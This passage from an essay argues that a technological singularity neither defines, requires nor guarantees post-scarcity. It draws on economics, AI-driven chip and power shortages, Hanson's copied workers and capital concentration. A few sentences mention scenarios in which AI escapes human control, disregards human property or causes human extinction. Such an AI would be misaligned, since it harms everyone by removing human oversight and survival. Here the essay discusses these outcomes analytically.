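Manu Saadia reaches a similar conclusion from science fiction in *Trekonomics* (2016), a book about the economy of *Star Trek*. Characters in the series have replicators, machines that make meals and most other objects on demand. People in the Federation, the alliance of planets that includes Earth, use them for free, while the Ferengi, a species devoted to commerce, charge customers for what the same machines make. Saadia concludes that the Federation's plenty is a political choice as well as a technical achievement.

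A society can have nearly free necessities without secure provision, or secure provision without nearly free necessities. Even if a loaf of bread costs a cent, a prisoner whose guards refuse to feed him can starve. A society where food is expensive can still make sure that everyone eats by sharing the cost. Secure provision seems the most useful of the three versions for judging a society, because it is the only one incompatible with widespread hunger. Its technological requirements are also low enough that a country with a very good welfare state might meet them with ordinary machines.

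### What would stay scarce

The strongest version of post-scarcity, in which nothing has an opportunity cost, may be impossible. Using a limited resource has an opportunity cost if somebody wants that resource for another purpose. To remove every such cost, a society would have to remove either the limits or the competing wants.

If 10,000 families each want one of the 1,000 plots on a stretch of seafront, 9,000 of them will go without, even if productivity rises a thousandfold. A plot that used to cost ten years' income will still cost ten years' income if every family earns a thousand times as much and bids accordingly. The families could take turns, which would give each of them about five weeks by the sea every year, but one family could have August only if another gave it up. Engineers could build artificial islands with more seafront, but these would not satisfy families who wanted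 this bay rather than just a sea view.

Land of this kind is scarce because there is only so much of it. A positional good, to use the economist Fred Hirsch's term from *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), is scarce because its value depends on others not having it. For example, only one person can be the best chess player in a city. If everyone there became ten times better at chess, there would still be only one best player, and if the city gave everyone the title, it would be worth nothing. Because people's wants conflict in such cases, no increase in production can satisfy them all.

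Human attention is also limited. If a million people each want a thousand others to listen to them for an hour a week, they need a billion hours of listening, but together they have only 168 million hours in a week, even without sleep. AI listeners could make up the difference for anyone happy to talk to a machine, but not for someone who wants a human audience.

Each person's time is scarce for the same reason. Someone who spends an evening with one friend cannot spend it with another, and a longer life would put off that choice without removing it.

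Physical resources are more flexible. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and he thinks such savings could stretch limited materials a very long way. But a society that used energy a trillion times more efficiently would still have to decide what to use it for, unless it could supply more than people wanted.

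In principle, people could reach the strongest version of post-scarcity by wanting very little. If nobody cared about rank, particular places or other people's attention, and everybody had as much time as they could use, scarcity might disappear. That would require people to change at least as much as the technology does.

### Foragers, an oil state and the Federation

In the 1960s, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society" because they wanted few things and could get them with little work. He relied on studies of foragers in southern Africa and northern Australia, who seemed to spend only three to five hours a day getting food. They owned little, but possessions were a burden to people who moved camp often.

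Critics replied that the hours left out much of the work. When Richard Lee, who had done the African research, later included making tools, preparing food and other chores, the total came to more than 40 hours a week. Many of the foragers also died in childhood. They probably came close to secure provision of food in good years, since they shared what they caught, but they fell far short on medicine. Their necessities were not nearly free either if the full working week is counted. Sahlins's example still shows that scarcity depends partly on what people want.

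In an oil-rich state such as Qatar, citizens receive free health care, education, water and electricity. But citizens are a small minority of the population, and the migrants who do most of the manual work do not receive the same benefits. Qatar therefore qualifies as a post-scarcity society only under a definition that leaves out most of its residents. Its wealth also depends on scarcity elsewhere, because its oil and gas would sell for very little if every country had as much as it needed.

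The Federation is the best of the three examples, at least as *Star Trek* usually portrays life on Earth. Replicators make necessities nearly free, and people get them without having to pay or hold a job. Yet the Federation does not meet the strongest definition, because only one person at a time can captain the *Enterprise*, and not everyone who would like to live at the Picard family's vineyard in France can do so.

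## Whether a singularity requires post-scarcity

*Star Trek*'s Federation has both astonishing machines and plenty for everyone, and many people expect a singularity to deliver the two together. To say that a singularity "requires" post-scarcity could mean any of three things:

1. Post-scarcity is part of what the word "singularity" means.
2. A society must reach post-scarcity before it can have a singularity.
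3. A singularity must lead to post-scarcity.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. The fairest definition of post-scarcity for testing them is secure provision, in which nobody lacks necessities. Requiring an end to all opportunity costs would be too strict, because no technology can give every family exclusive use of the same stretch of seafront.

### Is plenty part of the definition?

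Singularity Utopia, a pseudonymous writer for the website Singularity-2045, argues for including post-scarcity in the definition. *Singularity Defined and Refined* (2013) describes the singularity as an explosion of intelligence that creates utopia, and calls post-scarcity a clearer way to define it. The argument depends on one premise: "Scarce intelligence is the source of all scarcity." On this view, people lack food, spaceships and longer lives because nobody is intelligent enough to provide them. Technology comes from intelligence, the argument goes, so an explosion of intelligence would also be an explosion of resources.

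One advantage of requiring post-scarcity is that nobody could think the singularity has already happened, since scarcity plainly still exists. Singularity Utopia complains that Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, treats the singularity as merely "dramatic technological change", which lets people claim that the iPhone was a singularity.

The premise is also true of many goods. Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, yet in the 1850s it cost more than silver because no one knew how to extract it cheaply. In 1886 two inventors independently found a cheap way to do this with electricity, and aluminium is now used in disposable drinks cans. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, uses this example in *Abundance* (2012), written with Steven Kotler.

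Some things would stay scarce however intelligent people became. Frohlich (2014), in *The One God Hypothesis, a Post-Singularity Scenario*, argues that physics makes scarcity unavoidable, because every mind needs energy and something to run on, and the laws of thermodynamics limit both. This is a good argument against promises of limitless resources, but it does little to rule out enough food and medicine, which would take a tiny fraction of the available sunlight. Frohlich also imagines enhanced people who can produce any emotion in themselves, no longer need company, and fight until one person has all the remaining energy. He admits that this scenario is speculation. It would require these people to lose all affection for one another and to expect to win a war against their equals.

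People can also go without because of how a society shares what it has. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had about 13% more food in 1943, when a famine killed perhaps three million people, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Many of the dead were labourers whose wages had not kept up with the price of rice. Historians dispute his harvest figures, but if he was roughly right, money or rations would have saved many of these people without any advance in farming.

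Singularity Utopia answers this objection in *Is The Singularity Happening Now?*, another essay from 2013, by defining post-scarcity as abundance so great that nobody could restrict it and nobody would need to distribute it. Work, money, crime and governments would disappear, and anyone could create a new universe. But this answer assumes that everyone would have access, without explaining why the people or machines that first controlled such power would let everyone else use it.

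Even if scarce intelligence did cause all scarcity, post-scarcity would be an effect of the singularity and not part of its definition. If the definition required post-scarcity, the arrival of a superintelligence that killed everyone would not count as a singularity, however far it surpassed human minds. Anyone may define the word this way because meanings change, as Singularity Utopia says, but they would then need another word for the event that Vinge and Chalmers wrote about.

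### Must plenty come first?

Hardly anyone argues outright that a society must reach post-scarcity before a singularity, but one can make a reasonable case for it. Better AI takes chips, electricity and skilled people. A society short of these has to choose between data centres and homes, and voters who cannot pay their electricity bills may choose homes. Perhaps only a society with plenty to spare could keep improving AI until it reached a singularity.

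However, self-improvement needs only enough resources for its next step. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, and each new model halves the computation needed to train an equally good one. The laboratory can then keep improving its models with the chips it already has. If each step instead took ten times as many chips as the last, the laboratory would need ten billion after five steps, and it would probably have to stop. Even then, a shortage of chips at one laboratory is different from a shortage of necessities for everyone, and the laboratory could get more chips by outbidding other buyers.

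AI companies did that with computer memory in 2026. In January, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) reported that the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix had already found buyers for everything it would make that year. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, and each bit of it takes up factory capacity that could have produced about three bits of ordinary memory. The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. Those figures imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

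Electricity was short too. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that power supplied to US data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. Many companies want to generate their own power, but *US AI boom faces electric shock* (Bousso, 2026) found that two leading makers of gas turbines had sold out for years ahead. *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026) reports that by November some companies were turning the engines of retired aircraft into generators, and Anthropic had listed power availability as a major risk in the prospectus for its share offering.

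AI research sped up anyway. METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled from October 2025 to October 2026, and the price of that memory chip rose more than fivefold over almost exactly the same months.

This is strong evidence that AI can speed up its own development without general abundance. It is weaker evidence that a complete intelligence explosion could happen without it, because an explosion might need far more chips and power than anyone can buy during a shortage. Anthropic might also have progressed faster with more chips and power.

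Other people bore much of the cost of the shortages. Herbst reports a forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by 16.7% in 2026, as AI companies outbid phone makers for memory. Arshad describes a Cornell University study of four electricity grids that found data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs of their growth in 2025. The costs hit lower-income and rural households hardest. Self-improving AI may therefore make some goods scarcer, at least for a time.

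Those households can vote, and on 3 November 2026 US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opposition on that scale could slow AI down considerably. To win voters over, companies might have to pay in full for new power lines or share some of their profits, either of which would cost much less than ending scarcity.

The government of a poor country can also force the development of a costly technology. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, two years after a famine that killed around a million people.

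### Must plenty follow?

The claim that a singularity would end scarcity is much more popular, and the case for it is much better. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that nanotechnology will let people make almost any product from cheap raw materials and instructions. Diamandis and Kotler point out that the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface carries thousands of times as much energy as people use. Elon Musk said in 2022 that humanoid robots would bring "a future of abundance" without poverty, and later predicted a "universal high income".

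Their ideas fit together into one argument:

1. Most of the cost of a product is the cost of somebody's work, either in making it or in an earlier stage, such as mining the ore.
2. After a singularity, machines could do the work at every stage, including the building of more machines.
3. Costs would then fall towards those of energy, land and raw materials, and energy from the Sun is plentiful.
4. Output would become so large that a very small share could support everyone.

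Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double every year. After ten such years, output would be 1,024 times as large. The world now produces roughly $14,000 of output per person per year. If the population stayed the same, a 1% tax on the larger output would pay everyone more than $140,000 a year. Governments in rich countries already collect about a third of output in taxes, so a government would not have to be especially generous to end poverty this way.

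This is a convincing argument that a singularity could end scarcity. If people stay in charge and machines take over physical production, that outcome may even be likely. But the last step needs somebody to collect the tax and pay it out. Kurzweil seems to accept this, since in 2018 he predicted that rich countries would introduce a universal basic income by the early 2030s, and most other countries by the end of that decade. That prediction is about politics, and AI could progress as he expects even if no parliament passes such a law.

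In *The End of History?*, Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar (2024) similarly suggest that a superintelligent AI might work out what to produce and how to produce it, leaving distribution as the main economic problem. They think distribution would depend largely on who controlled the AI.

For plenty to follow necessarily, there must be no possible singularity that leaves people in want. Writers have described several.

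### Extinction and copied workers

Vinge's 1993 paper lists human extinction as one possible result of the singularity. For example, machines that did not need people might cover the world's farmland with solar panels. This would still meet his definition of a singularity, but it would not create a post-scarcity society, which requires living people who have what they need.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes a future with widespread want but no extinction. Engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software. These minds, which he calls ems, can do any job a person can and are easy to copy. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $20. Its owner and every competitor can profit by running more copies, until there are so many ems that the wage falls to little more than $1. Human workers have avoided this partly because raising one takes about 20 years.

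Hanson's economy grows extremely fast, yet a typical em earns barely enough to pay for its computer hardware, energy and cooling. Ordinary humans cannot compete for jobs at those wages, so those who have investments live on them.

This scenario may not count as a singularity. It would transform human life fast enough to meet Kurzweil's definition, but Yudkowsky does not count it as an intelligence explosion. The ems may also not be poor in the usual sense, since Hanson expects them to enjoy pleasant virtual surroundings without hunger or disease. They would still be insecure, because an em that could no longer pay for its hardware would have to run more slowly or stop. People without investments would be poor in the usual sense.

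Brain scanning now seems unlikely to arrive before human-level AI, but Hanson's reasoning about wages applies to any worker that owners can copy cheaply. Low pay for AI workers would matter even if they had no feelings and so weren't harmed by it, because people would have to accept the same pay to compete with them.

### Concentrated ownership

A singularity might also leave people who own no machines in poverty, even if humanity survives and keeps control of the machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that machines could compete with people for land and energy until those without capital could no longer afford necessities. They also argued that taxes could compensate the losers, because total output would be larger.

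Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why ownership would matter much more than it does now. Today, when investors buy more machines, each additional machine earns less because there are too few workers to use them all. The workers become more valuable, and wages rise. This has kept capital owners' share of income between 20% and 40% in developed countries. If robots could do all the work, investors could add machines without adding workers, and the owners' share would rise towards 100%.

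Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to be even higher than the wealth figure, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. Richer people also tend to save more and have access to better investments.

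People can be unequal without being poor, though. Suppose one family's fortune grows by 30% a year and another's by 20%. After 50 years, the ratio of the first fortune to the second is 55 times what it was, but the second family is about 9,000 times as rich as it was. A family with no capital and no wages, however, still has nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so without wages or help they would be in that position.

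Poor countries could have the same problem. They have often grown faster than rich ones because imported machinery made their many workers far more productive. Trammell and Patel cite a 2021 paper in which Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this advantage will end when machines can replace workers. Oil and minerals would help only a little, because natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income. A tax in the United States could end poverty there without reducing it in poor countries such as Malawi.

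Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a larger share for owners is very different from a share of 100%. Workers would lose everything only if they had no comparative advantage in any task, or if capital kept growing without limit. Capital grows only while new machines earn enough to reward savers and replace old machines. Fast progress makes this harder because machines lose value sooner. If savers want 5% a year and a $100,000 robot loses half its value in a year because better ones appear, it has to earn $55,000 that year. Owners might therefore end up with 60% or 70% of income, and workers would still have wages.

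That is a good objection to the claim that workers' share must fall to zero, but it gives less reason to think workers would avoid poverty. Workers can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on if a machine does the same job for less than the price of a person's food. Whether they could live on their wages would depend on how much land and energy the machines left for growing food.

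In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Trammell and Patel's arithmetic but not their assumptions that people will keep control of AI and that it will respect their property. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares assuming this to writing a claim of ownership on a card and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz thinks that if people did stay in control, a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. He agrees that without any redistribution, those with neither capital nor useful labour would die.

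Trammell and Patel also think redistribution would be easier in some ways, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work. Their main worry is that owners would move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If she puts all her new investment in the other country, her capital there doubles in about a decade at returns of 5% a year, and in less than a year at returns of 100%. However, the tax they discuss is meant to limit inequality, and a 1% tax to pay for necessities would give owners much less reason to move their capital.

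These replies make abundance after a singularity seem quite achievable, provided that people keep control of the machines and someone arranges to share the output. Because abundance depends on those conditions, it does not necessarily follow from a singularity.

### Plenty without a singularity

Ordinary economic growth might end scarcity, as Keynes expected, and that would weaken the link between post-scarcity and a singularity. At 2% a year, income per person grows about sevenfold in a century and 52-fold in two. After two centuries, world income per person would be over $700,000 a year at today's prices, without any self-improving machines. Care and teaching might still be expensive because of Baumol's cost disease, but a society that rich could easily afford them.

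Ordinary technology has already ended some kinds of want. A vaccine and a well-organised campaign eradicated smallpox, and nobody has needed to buy protection from it since the World Health Organization declared it gone in 1980. In China, industrial growth and government programmes took nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty in about 40 years.

Food shows how much scarcity depends on distribution. Farms already supply almost 3,000 calories per person per day, more than most people need, yet hundreds of millions go hungry. Ending hunger would require better transport and storage, higher incomes and, in some places, an end to war, but not superintelligence.

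Max Tegmark imagined 12 possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar reproduce his table of them. Eight include a superintelligence. Humans no longer exist in two of those eight, and are unhappy or only partly happy in the other six. The one future in which he thought people would probably be happy, an "egalitarian utopia", has no superintelligence. Tegmark could evidently imagine a singularity and a good society existing separately. However, one writer's scenarios cannot show how likely any of this is, and happiness is not the same as plenty.

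All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | Everyone has necessities | Many people go without |
|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | Self-improving AI runs an economy that doubles every year for ten years. A 1% tax pays everyone over $140,000 a year. | The same AI runs the same economy, but there is no tax. Machines do all the work, and people who own nothing get nothing. |
| **No singularity** | Income per person grows by 2% a year for 200 years, and ordinary welfare states cover everyone. | In 2026, people still direct AI research, and hundreds of millions of people go hungry. |

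The two singularity cases have the same technology and differ only in a tax. The placement of 2026 in the table is debatable. Under a loose reading of the popular definition, it belongs in the cell above, but moving it there would not change anyone's material circumstances.

### Why the difference matters

On Diamandis's podcast in January 2026, Musk advised listeners not to worry about saving for retirement, because savings would not matter in 10 or 20 years. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a significant share of the future to accumulate capital as early as possible. All three expect machines to take over nearly all work. They give opposite advice because they disagree about who will receive what the machines produce, and no forecast of AI progress can settle that. Saving seems the safer choice, since saving unnecessarily would do a person much less harm than unexpected poverty.

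Confusing the two conditions can also make people overlook a singularity. Singularity Utopia treats scarcity as clear evidence that an intelligence explosion has not happened. But a laboratory can release a better model within months, while a power station takes years to build, so poverty would probably continue for some time even after the best kind of singularity began. Similarly, historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to the late eighteenth century, but the real wages of many British workers hardly rose until about the 1840s.

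### Would an unshared singularity be a bad one?

Some people who say that a singularity requires post-scarcity may mean that a singularity would not be worth having without it. This is a moral claim compatible with any definition of the singularity, since a person can believe that a singularity has happened and that it was a disaster.

People who agree that the gains should be shared can still disagree about how equally. Mowshowitz would be delighted to be a thousand times richer and never grow old, even if other people owned galaxies. By his account, Patel would object to such inequality even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz is right that giving everyone enough would end want, but he also concedes that great wealth tends to become political power, which is a practical reason to care about inequality. People who depend on a payment from the owners of galaxies may be unable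 to stop them from cancelling it.

A singularity could probably be good even if not everyone gained from it. If it produced a cure for cancer that reached half the world and left the other half no worse off, that would be unfair but still much better than no cure. If it also took away the other half's wages and farmland, the cure would not justify the harm.
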